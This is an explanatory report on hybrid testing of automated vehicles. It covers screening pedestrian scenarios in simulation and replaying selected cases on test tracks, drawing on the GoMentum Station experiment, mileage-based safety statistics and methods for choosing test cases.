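# Hybrid testing of autonomous vehicles: screening scenarios in simulation and validating them on test tracks

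## What is hybrid testing, and why is it used?

In hybrid testing, engineers test automated vehicles partly in simulation and partly on a closed track. They run many driving situations in a simulator, then repeat a selected few with a real vehicle. *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* (2026), a paper on simulator design, describes it as common to simulate first and then test selected cases in the real world. A simulator can run thousands of situations in the time a track crew needs for a handful. But its results are only as good as its models, so engineers check those results on the track.

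### The driving system and the test

Hybrid testing is used to test an automated driving system, the software and hardware that steers, brakes and accelerates in place of a human driver. Engineers usually divide the system into parts. Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects and their positions. Prediction estimates where each object will go next, planning chooses the car's path and speed, and control converts the plan into commands to the steering, brakes and motor. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, distinguishes these modular designs from end-to-end ones, in which a trained model replaces some or all of the parts between sensor data and driving commands.

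If an autonomous car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian steps off the kerb, stops partway across, and then walks on, any part of the car's driving system could cause an accident. Perception might lose track of the pedestrian, or prediction might classify the pause as a decision to let the car pass. Planning might leave too small a gap, or control might apply the brakes too late.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, took this situation from a simulator to GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They described the pedestrian's behaviour with three numbers: the delay before setting off, the distance walked before hesitating, and the length of the pause. Everything else about the crossing stayed fixed, including a walking speed of one metre per second. The situation with its three adjustable numbers is a scenario. Once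 every number has a value (the pedestrian sets off after nine seconds, walks three metres, waits for two seconds), it becomes a test case, which a computer or a track crew can run.

Even with one pedestrian at one junction, 20 values for each of the three numbers give 8,000 combinations. At 15 minutes per physical run, testing them all would take 2,000 hours, or about a working year.

*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) makes finer distinctions, using four levels of scenario that originated in PEGASUS, a German research project on validating automated driving. A functional scenario is a description in words, an abstract scenario puts that description into a formal language, a logical scenario gives each parameter a range, and a concrete scenario, or test case, fixes every value.

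### Simulators, tracks and public roads

Simulating the hesitating pedestrian takes some computing time. The pedestrian pauses for exactly two seconds on every run, many copies of the test can run at once, and nobody gets hurt if the car fails to stop. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes simulation as the only workable option for conditions that are too rare to wait for or too dangerous to stage. However, simulation is less realistic than a physical test because the road, the traffic, the sensors and the car's dynamics are all models that only approximate the real thing. The difference between a simulated run and the matching physical one is usually called the reality gap.

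Closed-track tests use a real car with its own sensors, computers and brakes. A dummy stands in for the pedestrian, so a collision may damage equipment but won't hurt a pedestrian. Testers have good but imperfect control over the conditions. The dummy may start moving slightly late, for example, so the same test case can produce slightly different runs. The labour involved limits how many track tests can be run. Fremont and colleagues describe these tests as expensive and slow to set up, which is why they put so much work into deciding which ones to run.

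Public roads are fully realistic, but the tester controls almost nothing on them. A test driver could circle the junction for weeks before anyone hesitated in this way, and that person would be at risk from the fault the test was meant to find. Each setting makes up for weaknesses in another, and *ADS* (2026), a proposed global regulation from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), would require manufacturers to use all three.

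### The mileage argument

The best-known argument against relying on road driving alone comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than human drivers'.

Let F be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, and R = 1 − F the chance of getting through that mile without one. If the miles are independent of each other, the chance of n clean miles in a row is Rⁿ. A fleet with a true failure rate of F could still produce a clean record by luck, and the tester has to drive far enough to make that luck improbable. For a confidence level C, this means driving until Rⁿ has fallen to 1 − C. Solving for n gives

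n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2013, so F, the number of deaths per mile, is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and because F is so small, the natural logarithm of R is almost exactly −F. The required distance is therefore about 3/F, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

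This is the easiest case because it assumes a perfect record. By the same method, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. More common events require far less driving, with 3.9 million miles needed without an injury and 1.6 million without a reported crash.

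When they wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The human benchmark has changed much less. *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, a release from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which puts the failure-free requirement at 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which raises the requirement to about 303 million miles because safer human drivers are harder to match.

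Waymo has now driven roughly the distance in the RAND calculation, but it still publishes no separate result for deaths. It says it hasn't driven enough miles in the areas where it operates for such a result to be statistically significant. Less severe outcomes take far fewer miles to measure. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covered about 50 million driverless miles and found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. Waymo now reports statistically significant reductions of 82% in crashes with injuries and 95% in crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

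I̶t is the timing that still causes trouble.

Waymo gathered those miles in service, after it had judged its cars safe enough to release, and it pools them over many software versions. A developer who wants evidence about a new version before release cannot wait for 275 million miles, and Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a software change can require new evidence. Track replays can expose faults and test the simulator, but forty runs at one junction cannot establish a fatality rate. Using them to estimate safety on the road takes further statistical analysis.

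### The hybrid loop

Hybrid testing runs as a loop: model, simulate, select, replay, compare, correct the simulator.

The modelling has three parts. Engineers build a digital twin, which is a simulated copy of a particular track or vehicle, based on measurements of it. They write the pedestrian scenario in a form that a computer can use to generate test cases. They also state a safety rule precisely enough for a computer to check it. The robustness value of a run is the margin by which the car kept the rule, and it is negative if the car broke the rule. For example, if the car must stay at least two metres from the pedestrian, a run with a closest approach of 3.5 metres has a robustness value of +1.5, and a run with a closest approach of 0.5 metres has a value of −1.5.

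The computer then draws test cases, simulates each one and records its robustness value. Engineers look at where the car fails and where it passes. It might fail when the pedestrian starts late and pauses briefly, for example, and pass nearly everywhere else. They take a few test cases from each region to the track, set the dummy's timing to match, and run the real car. Using simulation to choose which cases to run physically is called screening, and repeating a case on the track is called a track replay.

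Afterwards they compare the two runs, checking both the outcome (whether the car kept its distance) and details such as speeds and braking points. If the real car braked half a second later than the simulated one, they look for the cause, correct the model and screen again. The seven-step procedure of Fremont and colleagues ends with the analysis of the track data, but a team that doesn't then correct the simulator will meet the same error in its next round of screening.

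In this report, hybrid testing means screening scenarios in simulation, then replaying the selected ones in separate, fully physical tests. Some engineers use the name for a different technique, in which a real car drives on an empty track and responds to virtual traffic in the same run. That technique is more specifically called vehicle-in-the-loop testing or mixed-reality testing.

### When the simulator and the track disagree

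Each replayed test case has two verdicts, and they can combine in four ways.

| | Fails on the real vehicle | Passes on the real vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Fails in simulation** | Confirmed failure | False alarm |
| **Passes in simulation** | Missed failure | Confirmed pass |

Transfer means that the simulation and track verdicts agree, as in a confirmed failure or a confirmed pass. A false alarm wastes a track run and may send engineers looking for a fault that exists only in the simulator. A missed failure is more dangerous, because a real fault stays in the car while the test record shows none. Lambertenghi and colleagues call the result "false confidence" and trace it to simulators that are more benign than reality. The table simplifies slightly, since a test case close to the limit may pass on one run and fail on the next.

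Missed failures are also harder to find. A team that replays only its simulated failures on the track can discover false alarms but never missed failures, so it also has to replay some simulated passes. The formula from the mileage argument gives an idea of how many. If the team picks ten simulated passes at random and the real car passes all ten, the team can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of simulated passes would fail on the track. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 replays without a failure.

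### Three meanings of efficiency

Claims that hybrid testing is efficient can refer to three different savings, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

One benefit of hybrid testing is that it can find more failures per track run. If one test case in fifty makes the real car fail, twenty track runs chosen at random would find 0.4 failures on average. If the team instead takes twenty simulated failures to the track and half of them also occur on the real car, it finds ten, a 25-fold gain. This is useful for debugging, but the ten failures can't be used to estimate how often the car fails in general, because the team chose cases that had already failed in simulation. The size of the gain also depends on what hybrid testing is compared with, and an experienced test engineer without a simulator would be unlikely to choose cases at random.

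Efficiency can also mean estimating a safety measure, such as the failure rate over the whole scenario, to a given precision with fewer physical runs. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many. If cheap simulated results can account for half of the variance in the physical results, half as many physical runs will give the same precision. A method could do this very well without ever uncovering a new fault. Kalra and Paddock meant this kind of efficiency when they offered their mileages as a benchmark for alternative methods.

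Hybrid testing saves time or money overall only if it avoids enough track runs. Let B be the time or money needed to build and check the digital twin, s the amount needed for a simulated run and t the amount needed for a track run. A campaign with N simulated runs and n track runs then takes B + sN + tn. If testing on the track alone would have taken m runs, the hybrid campaign takes less only when t(m − n) is greater than B + sN. For example, a twin that takes as much time or money as 200 track runs has to make more than 200 track runs unnecessary before it saves anything. A developer who retests every software version at the same junction for years may easily avoid that many. A team that tests one scenario once can spend more in total than it would on the track alone, even with the 25-fold gain in failures per run.

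## How does a simulated scenario become a track test?

In 2020, Fremont and colleagues took the hesitating-pedestrian scenario through every stage, from a written description to a test with a dummy on a real road. The team included researchers from the University of California, the LG Electronics engineers who wrote the simulator, and the Northern California branch of the AAA, the American motoring association. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. That version is now at least six years old, so its mistakes are poor evidence about current cars, but the procedure is still a good model of hybrid testing. The experiment is also small enough that readers can do most of the arithmetic by hand.

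### A copy of the track

GoMentum Station covers 2,100 acres in Concord, California, with 19 miles of road and 48 intersections. *LGSVL Simulator* (Rong, Shin and colleagues, 2020) describes a digital twin that LG and AAA built of part of the site. LG's simulator runs on Unity, a video game engine. To copy a real place, the simulator's developers turn logged camera images and lidar measurements into a three-dimensional model of the road and its surroundings.

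The twin also needs a high-definition map, a machine-readable record of lanes, boundaries, signals, signs and walking routes. Apollo uses the map to plan its path. The simulator can import and export these maps, so the simulated car and the real one can use the same map. If they used separate maps that placed the lane half a metre apart, the car would pass the pedestrian at different distances in simulation and on the track, and the track crew would end up investigating a surveying error.

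During a simulated run, the simulator generates the camera images, lidar points and GPS readings that the car would receive at each moment. Apollo, the driving software, processes them as it would on the road and returns driving commands, which the simulator uses to move the car. Running the real driving software with everything else simulated is called software-in-the-loop testing.

Engineers can also skip the simulated sensors and give Apollo's planner a list of objects with their exact positions. This is useful for testing the planner alone, but it can't reveal a case in which the car loses track of the pedestrian. The simulator's own model of vehicle dynamics is also basic, though Rong and colleagues made it possible to connect a more detailed external one.

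### The pedestrian as a program

Fremont and colleagues wrote the scenario in Scenic, a programming language for describing the surroundings of a car or robot. In Scenic, the pedestrian's delay can be a range with a probability distribution over it, rather than a single number. *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with SCENIC and VERIFAI* (Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines a Scenic program as a distribution over configurations. Each draw fixes every value and yields a test case.

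Behaviour in Scenic can also depend on what happens during the run. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that follows its lane until it comes within a certain distance of a stationary car, then changes lane. The program draws that distance uniformly between 1 and 15 metres, so a dozen lines of code cover both early lane changes and last-moment swerves.

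The hesitating pedestrian is simpler. Let D be the delay before setting off, w the distance walked before hesitating and h the length of the pause. At the fixed walking speed of one metre per second, the pedestrian's distance from the starting point at time t is

- 0 until t = D
- t − D from then until t = D + w
- w from then until t = D + w + h
- t − D − h afterwards

The pedestrian waits nine seconds, walks three metres and pauses for two seconds, stopping at 12 seconds and moving again at 14. Whether the case is dangerous depends mostly on where the car is around that time.

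Any failure rate from such a program depends on the ranges the engineers choose. If they allow pedestrian delays so long that the car has already left the junction, the share of unsafe cases falls without any change to the car. Real pedestrians' delays follow some other distribution, which nobody in this experiment tried to measure.

### The safety rule

VerifAI, a toolkit from the same research group, connects the Scenic program to the simulator. It draws a test case, has the simulator run it, and scores the result against a safety rule. In this experiment, the car had to stay at least 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. If d(t) is the distance between them at time t, the robustness value of a run is

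ρ = min over t of [d(t) − 2.5]

A collision, with a distance of zero, therefore scores −2.5.

The minimum comes from the word "always" in the rule. VerifAI accepts rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen and when, and each connective determines how the score is calculated. "Always" takes the lowest margin over the run, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.

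A rule about distance alone is not enough because a parked car would satisfy it, so an engineer might add that the car must clear the junction within 60 seconds. The combined score is then the lower of a margin in metres and a margin in seconds, so somebody has to decide how many seconds count as much as one metre.

Unlike a plain pass or fail, a graded score ranks the passing runs. A car that misses the pedestrian's safety zone by ten centimetres and a car that stops 20 metres away both pass, but only the first run is an obvious candidate for a track test.

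### From 1,294 cases to seven

Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 test cases, of which about 2% (roughly 26) broke the rule. At the track crew's later pace, repeating all 1,294 with the real car would have taken 216 to 324 hours of track time.

They picked seven cases: two that had failed in simulation, three that were marginal, and two that had passed safely. On the track, the failures could expose the simulator's false alarms, and the safe cases could expose failures it had missed. The marginal cases had robustness values close to zero, so a small error in the simulator could change the verdict. Other teams use different selection rules, some of them automatic.

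Fremont and colleagues left out one group of unsafe cases because the track equipment could not easily reproduce it. The decision was sensible at the time, but it means the experiment provides no evidence on whether those failures were real. The two failing cases also represent only the simulated failures that could be reproduced with a dummy on a track, and those may well be the ones that a simulator models best.

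The crew also did not run any randomly chosen cases, which would have been the natural comparison for a claim that simulation identifies useful tests.

### Moving a dummy across a road

Eight people took half a day to set up the track. They then made about 25 runs of 10 to 15 minutes each, or between four and six hours of driving. If half a day means four hours and everyone stayed to the end, the seven test cases took roughly 65 to 80 person-hours on site, not counting work on the digital twin. Whether the screening saves more work than the digital twin requires depends on how many track runs it replaces.

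A moving platform carried a dummy pedestrian across the road. 4activeSystems' *4activeSB* (2024), a data sheet for equipment of this kind, lists a top speed of 20 kilometres per hour, an acceleration of 3.5 metres per second squared and a crossing distance of up to 40 metres. At that acceleration, the dummy reaches a walking speed of one metre per second in about 0.3 seconds, after about 14 centimetres. The simulated pedestrian in the formula above reaches that speed instantly, but the difference is too small to matter much.

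The company says installation takes about 30 minutes. If the 2020 crew used a similar platform, they spent most of the half-day on something other than the dummy.

Timing was a bigger problem than speed. The crew triggered the dummy by hand after a countdown. If the car approaches at five metres per second (18 kilometres per hour) and the operator presses the button half a second late, the car is 2.5 metres further along than planned, which is the entire safety margin. A late trigger can therefore turn a simulated failure into a physical pass, or the reverse, even if the simulator is perfect.

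The platform in 4activeSystems' *4activeSB* has better triggers. It can start when the car breaks a light beam or when GPS shows the car at a chosen point. Either method ties the pedestrian's start to the car's position, so the operator's reactions don't affect the test. It also changes the test slightly, because the pedestrian in the GoMentum scenario starts walking after a fixed time, wherever the car is. To replay that scenario with a position trigger, engineers have to work out from the simulation where the car was when the pedestrian started walking.

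A belt pulls this platform along a straight line, which suits a pedestrian who stops and then continues but is less suited to one who turns round. AB Dynamics, a maker of vehicle test equipment, has since launched a platform called the Spin that can turn on the spot. Its steering rotates through 90 degrees in 0.2 seconds, and Just Auto, a trade news site, says it can imitate a pedestrian walking back across the road or a child weaving between parked cars. Equipment like this lets a crew check more of the failures found in simulation.

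ISO/TS 19206-7, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025), now sets out how to verify that a platform moves its dummy as accurately as a test protocol requires. It does not cover synchronisation with the car under test, so a crew whose platform meets the specification could still have the countdown problem.

### Twenty-three runs

Fremont and colleagues reported 23 runs of the seven cases.

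| Verdict in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe | Safe | Agreement | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failing (2 cases) | 8 | 5 | 3 | 62.5% unsafe | 24 to 91% |
| Marginal or safe (5 cases) | 15 | 1 | 14 | 93.3% safe | 68 to 99.8% |

The car hit the dummy in one of the five unsafe track runs of scenarios that had failed in simulation. That result may be more useful than the percentages to a developer who wants to find and fix faults.

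The percentages are imprecise. The intervals in the table come from the exact binomial method, which finds the true rates compatible with the count. If the real car failed in only 24% of such runs, five or more failures in eight would occur about one time in 40. If it failed in 91% of them, five or fewer would be about equally rare. Any rate in between is compatible with the result, so the simulator's failures could be mostly false alarms or nearly all real.

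Even these intervals are too narrow, because the binomial method assumes that each of the eight runs was drawn independently from all the simulated failures. The runs were actually repeats of two test cases, with the same car and dummy at the same junction. If something about one case makes it fail on the track, such as a pause that Apollo handles badly, it will tend to fail each time. Repeating it shows how consistent that case is but provides very little information about the other simulated failures.

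Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If a team runs each case m times, and r is the correlation between runs of the same case, n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With eight runs split evenly between two cases and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 3.2. With a correlation of 1, it comes to two, which is simply the number of cases.

The same problem weakens the comparison between the two rows of the table. If all 23 runs were independent and the simulator's verdict made no difference, at least five of the six unsafe runs would fall in the group that failed in simulation less than 1% of the time. On that assumption, the result looks like strong evidence that screening worked. If each of the seven cases counts only once, the best possible result would be that the two simulated failures were unsafe and the other five cases were safe. That would happen by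 chance one time in 21, because there are 21 ways to pick two cases out of seven. The actual result was weaker still, since one of the other 15 runs was also unsafe.

The experiment can't measure how much better screening was than picking cases at random, because it included no random cases on the track. If random cases failed there 2% of the time, as they did in simulation, the 62.5% failure rate for screened cases would be about 31 times as high. If the real car performed worse than the simulated one and random cases failed 20% of the time, the rate for screened cases would be only about three times as high. About twenty random runs would have helped distinguish these possibilities, but they would have taken another day with the crew.

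The single unsafe run in the second row matters despite the 93.3% success rate, because a simulator can be right in 93% of its passes and still miss more failures than it finds. About 1,268 of the simulated cases, nearly all of them, were passes. If one in 15 of those would be unsafe on the track, the simulator would have missed about 85 failures, compared with about 16 real failures among the 26 cases it flagged. The true number missed is probably lower, because three of the five cases in that row were marginal and most simulated passes were presumably not.

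### Measuring the distance between two drives

A simulated run and a physical run of the same test case can both be judged safe even though the simulated car stopped early and the real one barely stopped. Fremont and colleagues therefore also compared the cars' trajectories, or paths over time, in these paired runs.

The obvious way to compare the simulated and real cars, measuring the distance between them at each instant, heavily penalises small delays. If both cars follow the same path at up to eight metres per second, but the real one does everything a second later, they are up to eight metres apart at the same clock time even though the driving is identical.

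The Skorokhod distance deals with this by allowing one clock to run fast or slow, at a price. Let x(t) and y(t) be the two trajectories and let r be a retiming, a function that matches each moment t in the first run with a moment r(t) in the second without ever going backwards. The distance is

D(x, y) = inf over r of max( sup over t of |r(t) − t| , sup over t of ‖x(t) − y(r(t))‖ )

For each retiming, the formula takes the largest shift in time or the largest remaining gap in space, whichever is bigger. The distance is the smallest value that any retiming gives. For the car that runs a second late, the best retiming shifts the clock by about 0.89 seconds and leaves a gap of about 0.89 metres, so the distance is about 0.89. The formula mixes seconds and metres, so the results are given in "units", and a second counts as much as a metre unless the engineers rescale one of them.

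Dynamic time warping, the other measure, also lines up the two trajectories before comparing them, but it adds up the gaps along the whole run. For trajectories sampled at points x₁, x₂, … and y₁, y₂, …, the total is built up step by step:

W(i, j) = ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖ + min[ W(i−1, j), W(i, j−1), W(i−1, j−1) ]

At each step, the method can advance along either trajectory or both, and it chooses the route with the smallest total difference so far. This basic form doesn't penalize time shifts, so the late car would score zero.

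The two measures also differ on brief errors. Suppose a GPS fault places the real car five metres to one side for half a second of a 20-second run. The Skorokhod distance is five metres, because it depends on the worst moment. With ten samples a second, time warping adds five gaps of five metres for a total of 25 metres, an average of 0.125 metres over the 200 samples. An engineer worried about a near miss would use the Skorokhod distance, while one tuning a vehicle model would probably prefer time warping.

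When Fremont and colleagues re-simulated the track tests, the simulated trajectories were between 5 and 11 units from the real ones on the Skorokhod measure. The measure counts one second as one metre, so even after the best retiming, the two runs were at least five metres or five seconds apart somewhere. Where the difference was in distance, it was at least twice the 2.5-metre safety margin. The simulated and real verdicts still agreed in 19 of the 23 runs.

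These results are compatible because the distance covers the whole drive, while the rule concerns only the closest approach. If the simulated car waits several seconds longer than the real one before pulling away after the pedestrian has gone, the distance between their trajectories grows but the verdict stays the same. Matching verdicts are less reassuring when the trajectories are this far apart, though, because two different ways of driving may lead to different verdicts when the pedestrian's timing changes.

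Fremont and colleagues found that simulations of the same test case differed from one another, which accounts for part of the distance between simulation and track. This is a little surprising, since Rong and colleagues advertised deterministic physics and repeatable tests. The simulations probably differed because Apollo ran as a separate program, so a message that arrived a few milliseconds late could change when the car braked. Lambertenghi and colleagues treat such variation as separate from the reality gap, though it makes the gap harder to measure. Testers can simulate each case several times and measure how far the simulations are from each other before attributing their distance from the track results to the simulator.

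Repeating simulations would also improve the screening. If identical runs vary, some of the 26 failures among 1,294 cases may have been unlucky runs of cases that usually pass. Re-running those 26 cases in simulation takes far less effort than finding this out on the track with eight people at a junction.

### Tracing the faults

Fremont and colleagues traced the car's unsafe behaviour to faults in perception, prediction and planning. They could do this because Apollo is modular, and engineers can record and inspect the intermediate results that its modules pass to one another.

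To diagnose a near miss, engineers first check whether the pedestrian stayed on the car's list of objects throughout, then whether the car predicted the pedestrian's path correctly. If both were right and the car still passed too close, the fault is in the planner. An end-to-end system may not provide these intermediate results, which would make the investigation much harder.

How far to trust the simulator also depends on where the fault lies. A planning fault depends mainly on positions and speeds, which a simulator can reproduce fairly well, while a perception fault depends on how laser pulses and light bounce off the pedestrian. The simulator used a model of a person and the track used a mannequin on a platform, and Apollo might have trouble with either but not with a human being. A track replay can confirm that a failure occurs with real sensors, but not that it would occur with a real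 pedestrian.

### After GoMentum

Rong and colleagues cited the experiment as evidence that their simulator was "effective at identifying relevant tests" for the track. They had built the simulator, and some of LG's engineers had worked on the experiment, so an independent repeat would have been valuable. A repeat would now be hard to arrange because LG suspended development of the simulator on 1 January 2022 and promised to keep its web service running only until the end of June that year. The last release needs that service to download its maps and vehicles. Anyone can still rebuild the simulator from its open source code, but the code for the web service isn't open.

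The research group does not appear to have published another track replay. In 2021, Viswanadha and colleagues used Scenic and VerifAI for an autonomous vehicle testing competition held entirely in simulation. LG's simulator has been discontinued, but Scenic now works with others, including CARLA and MetaDrive. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems, uses Scenic to describe scenarios.

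Around the same time as the GoMentum experiment, AAA worked with the University of Waterloo in Canada on a broader comparison, running six tests on a closed course, in simulation and in mixed reality. *Modes of Automated Driving System Scenario Testing* (2020) covers pedestrians, other vehicles and debris on the road, and ends with advice on when to use each method. The tests used Waterloo's own automated car, so they do not replicate the GoMentum result.

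In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021), several of whom had worked on the GoMentum experiment, proposed checking simulated failures against recordings of real driving instead of on a track. In the 2025 version of the work, Kim and colleagues call physical reconstruction "labor intensive and not a scalable validation method" and cite track testing as the example.

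Their method starts with the Scenic program for a simulated failure, along with recordings in which each road user's position and behaviour are labelled. An algorithm converts the program into state machines, one for each road user's behaviour, and searches for stretches of recording that the program could have produced. For the hesitating pedestrian, it would look for people who stepped out, stopped and went on. Engineers then run the driving software on the real sensor data from those stretches to see whether the failure recurs. In their experiments, the search was more accurate than commercial AI models that answer questions about video, and orders of magnitude faster.

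Searching recorded drives for the scenario replaces a day at the track with a database query, but it answers a narrower question. A recording can show whether the perception software loses track of a real pedestrian, rather than a dummy, who pauses in the road. But the software under test can't change how the recorded car moved, so the recording can't show whether the car would have stopped in time. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which the inputs that caused failures differed between tests on recorded data and tests in which the car responded to the software. If the data lacks the scenario, the search finds nothing, and engineers can check the simulated failure only by staging it on the track.

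## Which scenarios should go to the track?

The number of possible test cases can be enormous. Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, cite a calculation that one set of scenarios had 10³¹ possible test cases, and that a reduction method still left 120 million. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) defines a relevant scenario as one that can occur where the vehicle will operate and is challenging enough that it might cause a failure, but far too many scenarios meet that definition to test them all on a track. Fremont and colleagues chose their seven cases by hand. Most published methods instead rank cases by a formula, and different formulas select different cases for the track.

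### Severity

The simplest rule is to pick the cases with the worst simulated outcomes. If engineers measure severity by the smallest distance to another road user, they sort the cases by robustness value and start with the lowest.

Time to collision is the other common measure. It is the time two road users would take to collide if they kept closing at their current rate. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, uses a version that works for vehicles approaching at any angle:

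TTC = −D / D′

Here D is the distance between the closest points of the two vehicles and D′ is its rate of change, which is negative while they approach each other. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. The lowest time to collision during a run measures the run's severity. Zhou classes a run as safety-critical if this value is at most two seconds, a near-crash if it is at most half a second, and a crash if it is zero.

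Zhou built a rear-end scenario with 60,480 possible test cases from Chinese crash records and ran Apollo in it in simulation. An adaptive search found 84% of the safety-critical cases and about 97% of the crashes.

Distance and time to collision can rank the same runs differently. A car driving alongside a cyclist with a steady gap of 40 centimetres has no time to collision, because the gap isn't shrinking. A car approaching a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second from 20 metres away has a time to collision of one second, though 20 metres may look like a safe distance. Neither measures harm, since both are zero for a bump at walking pace and for a crash at 60 kilometres per hour.

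Ranking by severity is a quick way to find failures, but the worst cases tend to be close variants of one another. If a pause of 2.0 seconds causes a collision, a pause of 2.1 seconds probably does too.

### The pass-fail boundary

Engineers can instead choose marginal cases, those with robustness values closest to zero. Suppose the real margin equals the simulated margin ρ plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of σ. The chance that the track verdict differs from the simulated one is then

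Φ(−|ρ| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If σ is one metre, a case with a simulated margin of 0.2 metres has a 42% chance of changing verdict, and a case with a margin of two metres has a 2% chance.

Boundary cases therefore show whether the simulator puts the limit of safe driving in the right place. They are also the hardest to interpret, because anything that varies on the track, such as the dummy's timing, can also change their verdicts. A team that tests only near the known boundary will miss a separate group of failures elsewhere in the scenario.

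### Coverage and near-duplicates

Coverage rules spread the tests over the whole range of parameters. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling*, assume that each tested case stands for a small neighbourhood of cases with the same result. Their coverage rate is

coverage = volume of all the neighbourhoods together / volume of the parameter space

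Where neighbourhoods overlap, the shared region counts only once, so a near-duplicate test case adds almost nothing. The algorithm treats the neighbourhoods as spheres that repel one another and moves new test cases apart to reduce the overlap.

The number of tests needed to cover a scenario grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If each test represents all values within 10% of a parameter's range on either side, it covers a fifth of that range. Three parameters then need at least 5³ = 125 tests, and six need 15,625. No track crew can cover a realistic scenario this way unless each test represents a much wider range of values than anyone has reason to trust.

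Clustering needs fewer tests because it covers only the cases that engineers already consider interesting. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a method that groups sampled cases with the k-means algorithm and uses the centre of each cluster as the final test case. Because the centre is an average, it may be a case that nobody has simulated. If the failures form a ring around a safe region, their average is a case that the vehicle would pass. Choosing the simulated case nearest the centre avoids this.

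Ali, Stocco and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems*, combined clustering with a ranking by difficulty. Their test cases are roads that a lane-keeping system has to follow. They cut each road into straights and bends, then clustered the sections by shape and by how the car had driven them in earlier runs, including how much its steering varied and how far it strayed from the lane centre. They kept up to three sections per cluster and selected roads that contained them. The order of testing depends on a score:

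P = 0.5G + 0.5D + H

G measures how complicated the road's shape is, D measures how difficult the road was for the car to drive, and H adds 0.25 if the road has caused a failure before.

On a dataset of 32,580 roads, this cut the number of tests by 89%. According to the abstract, the remaining tests found 79% of the failures on average, but the results for individual campaigns average 73%, which is also the figure in the conclusion. Nearly all of the benefit came from the driving data. In one of the three groups of campaigns, selection by shape alone kept about 18% of the roads and found 18% of the failures, no better than picking at random. Adding the driving data raised the share of failures found to 82%.

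These results are stronger evidence that the method finds known failures again than that it finds new ones, because it uses data from earlier runs and gives extra points for earlier failures. When Ali and colleagues ran the selected roads with a different driving system, the two systems' failures overlapped by only 34% on average. They evaluated the method only in simulation, so the 89% is a saving in simulator runs, and there is no evidence yet that the selected roads would be the right ones to build on a track.

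### Frequency multiplied by difficulty

A dangerous case matters more if it happens often. Let p(x) be the share of real traffic situations that match test case x, and P(A|x) the chance of a failure A in that case. The case's contribution to the overall failure rate is

p(x) · P(A|x)

and adding this up over every case gives the failure rate itself. A situation that occurs in one crossing in 10,000 and always causes a failure contributes as much as one that occurs in every hundredth crossing and causes a failure 1% of the time.

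This rule directs testing toward the faults that would cause the most failures on the road. It needs data on real traffic, and it can rank a rare but deadly case below a common but minor one unless engineers also weight cases by harm. Importance sampling uses the same two quantities but draws cases at random and then weights the results.

### Eight cases and three slots

A small example shows the conflict between these rules. Suppose a team has simulated eight cases that differ only in the pedestrian's delay, so cases with similar delays are similar. All the values are invented. The chance of failing on the track comes from the normal-error formula, with σ set to one metre.

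| Case | Delay (s) | Robustness value (m) | Share of crossings | Chance of failing on the track | Share × chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | +4.0 | 30% | under 0.1% | 0.0% |
| B | 3.0 | +1.5 | 25% | 7% | 1.7% |
| C | 5.0 | +0.2 | 12% | 42% | 5.0% |
| D | 7.0 | −1.8 | 2% | 96% | 1.9% |
| E | 7.2 | −2.0 | 1% | 98% | 1.0% |
| F | 7.4 | −1.9 | 1% | 97% | 1.0% |
| G | 10.0 | −0.3 | 8% | 62% | 4.9% |
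| H | 14.0 | +3.0 | 21% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

With three track slots, the rules give these selections:

| Rule | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Most severe | E, F, D |
| Closest to the boundary | C, G, B |
| Most widely spread delays | A, F, H |
| Most severe, at least one second apart | E, G, C |
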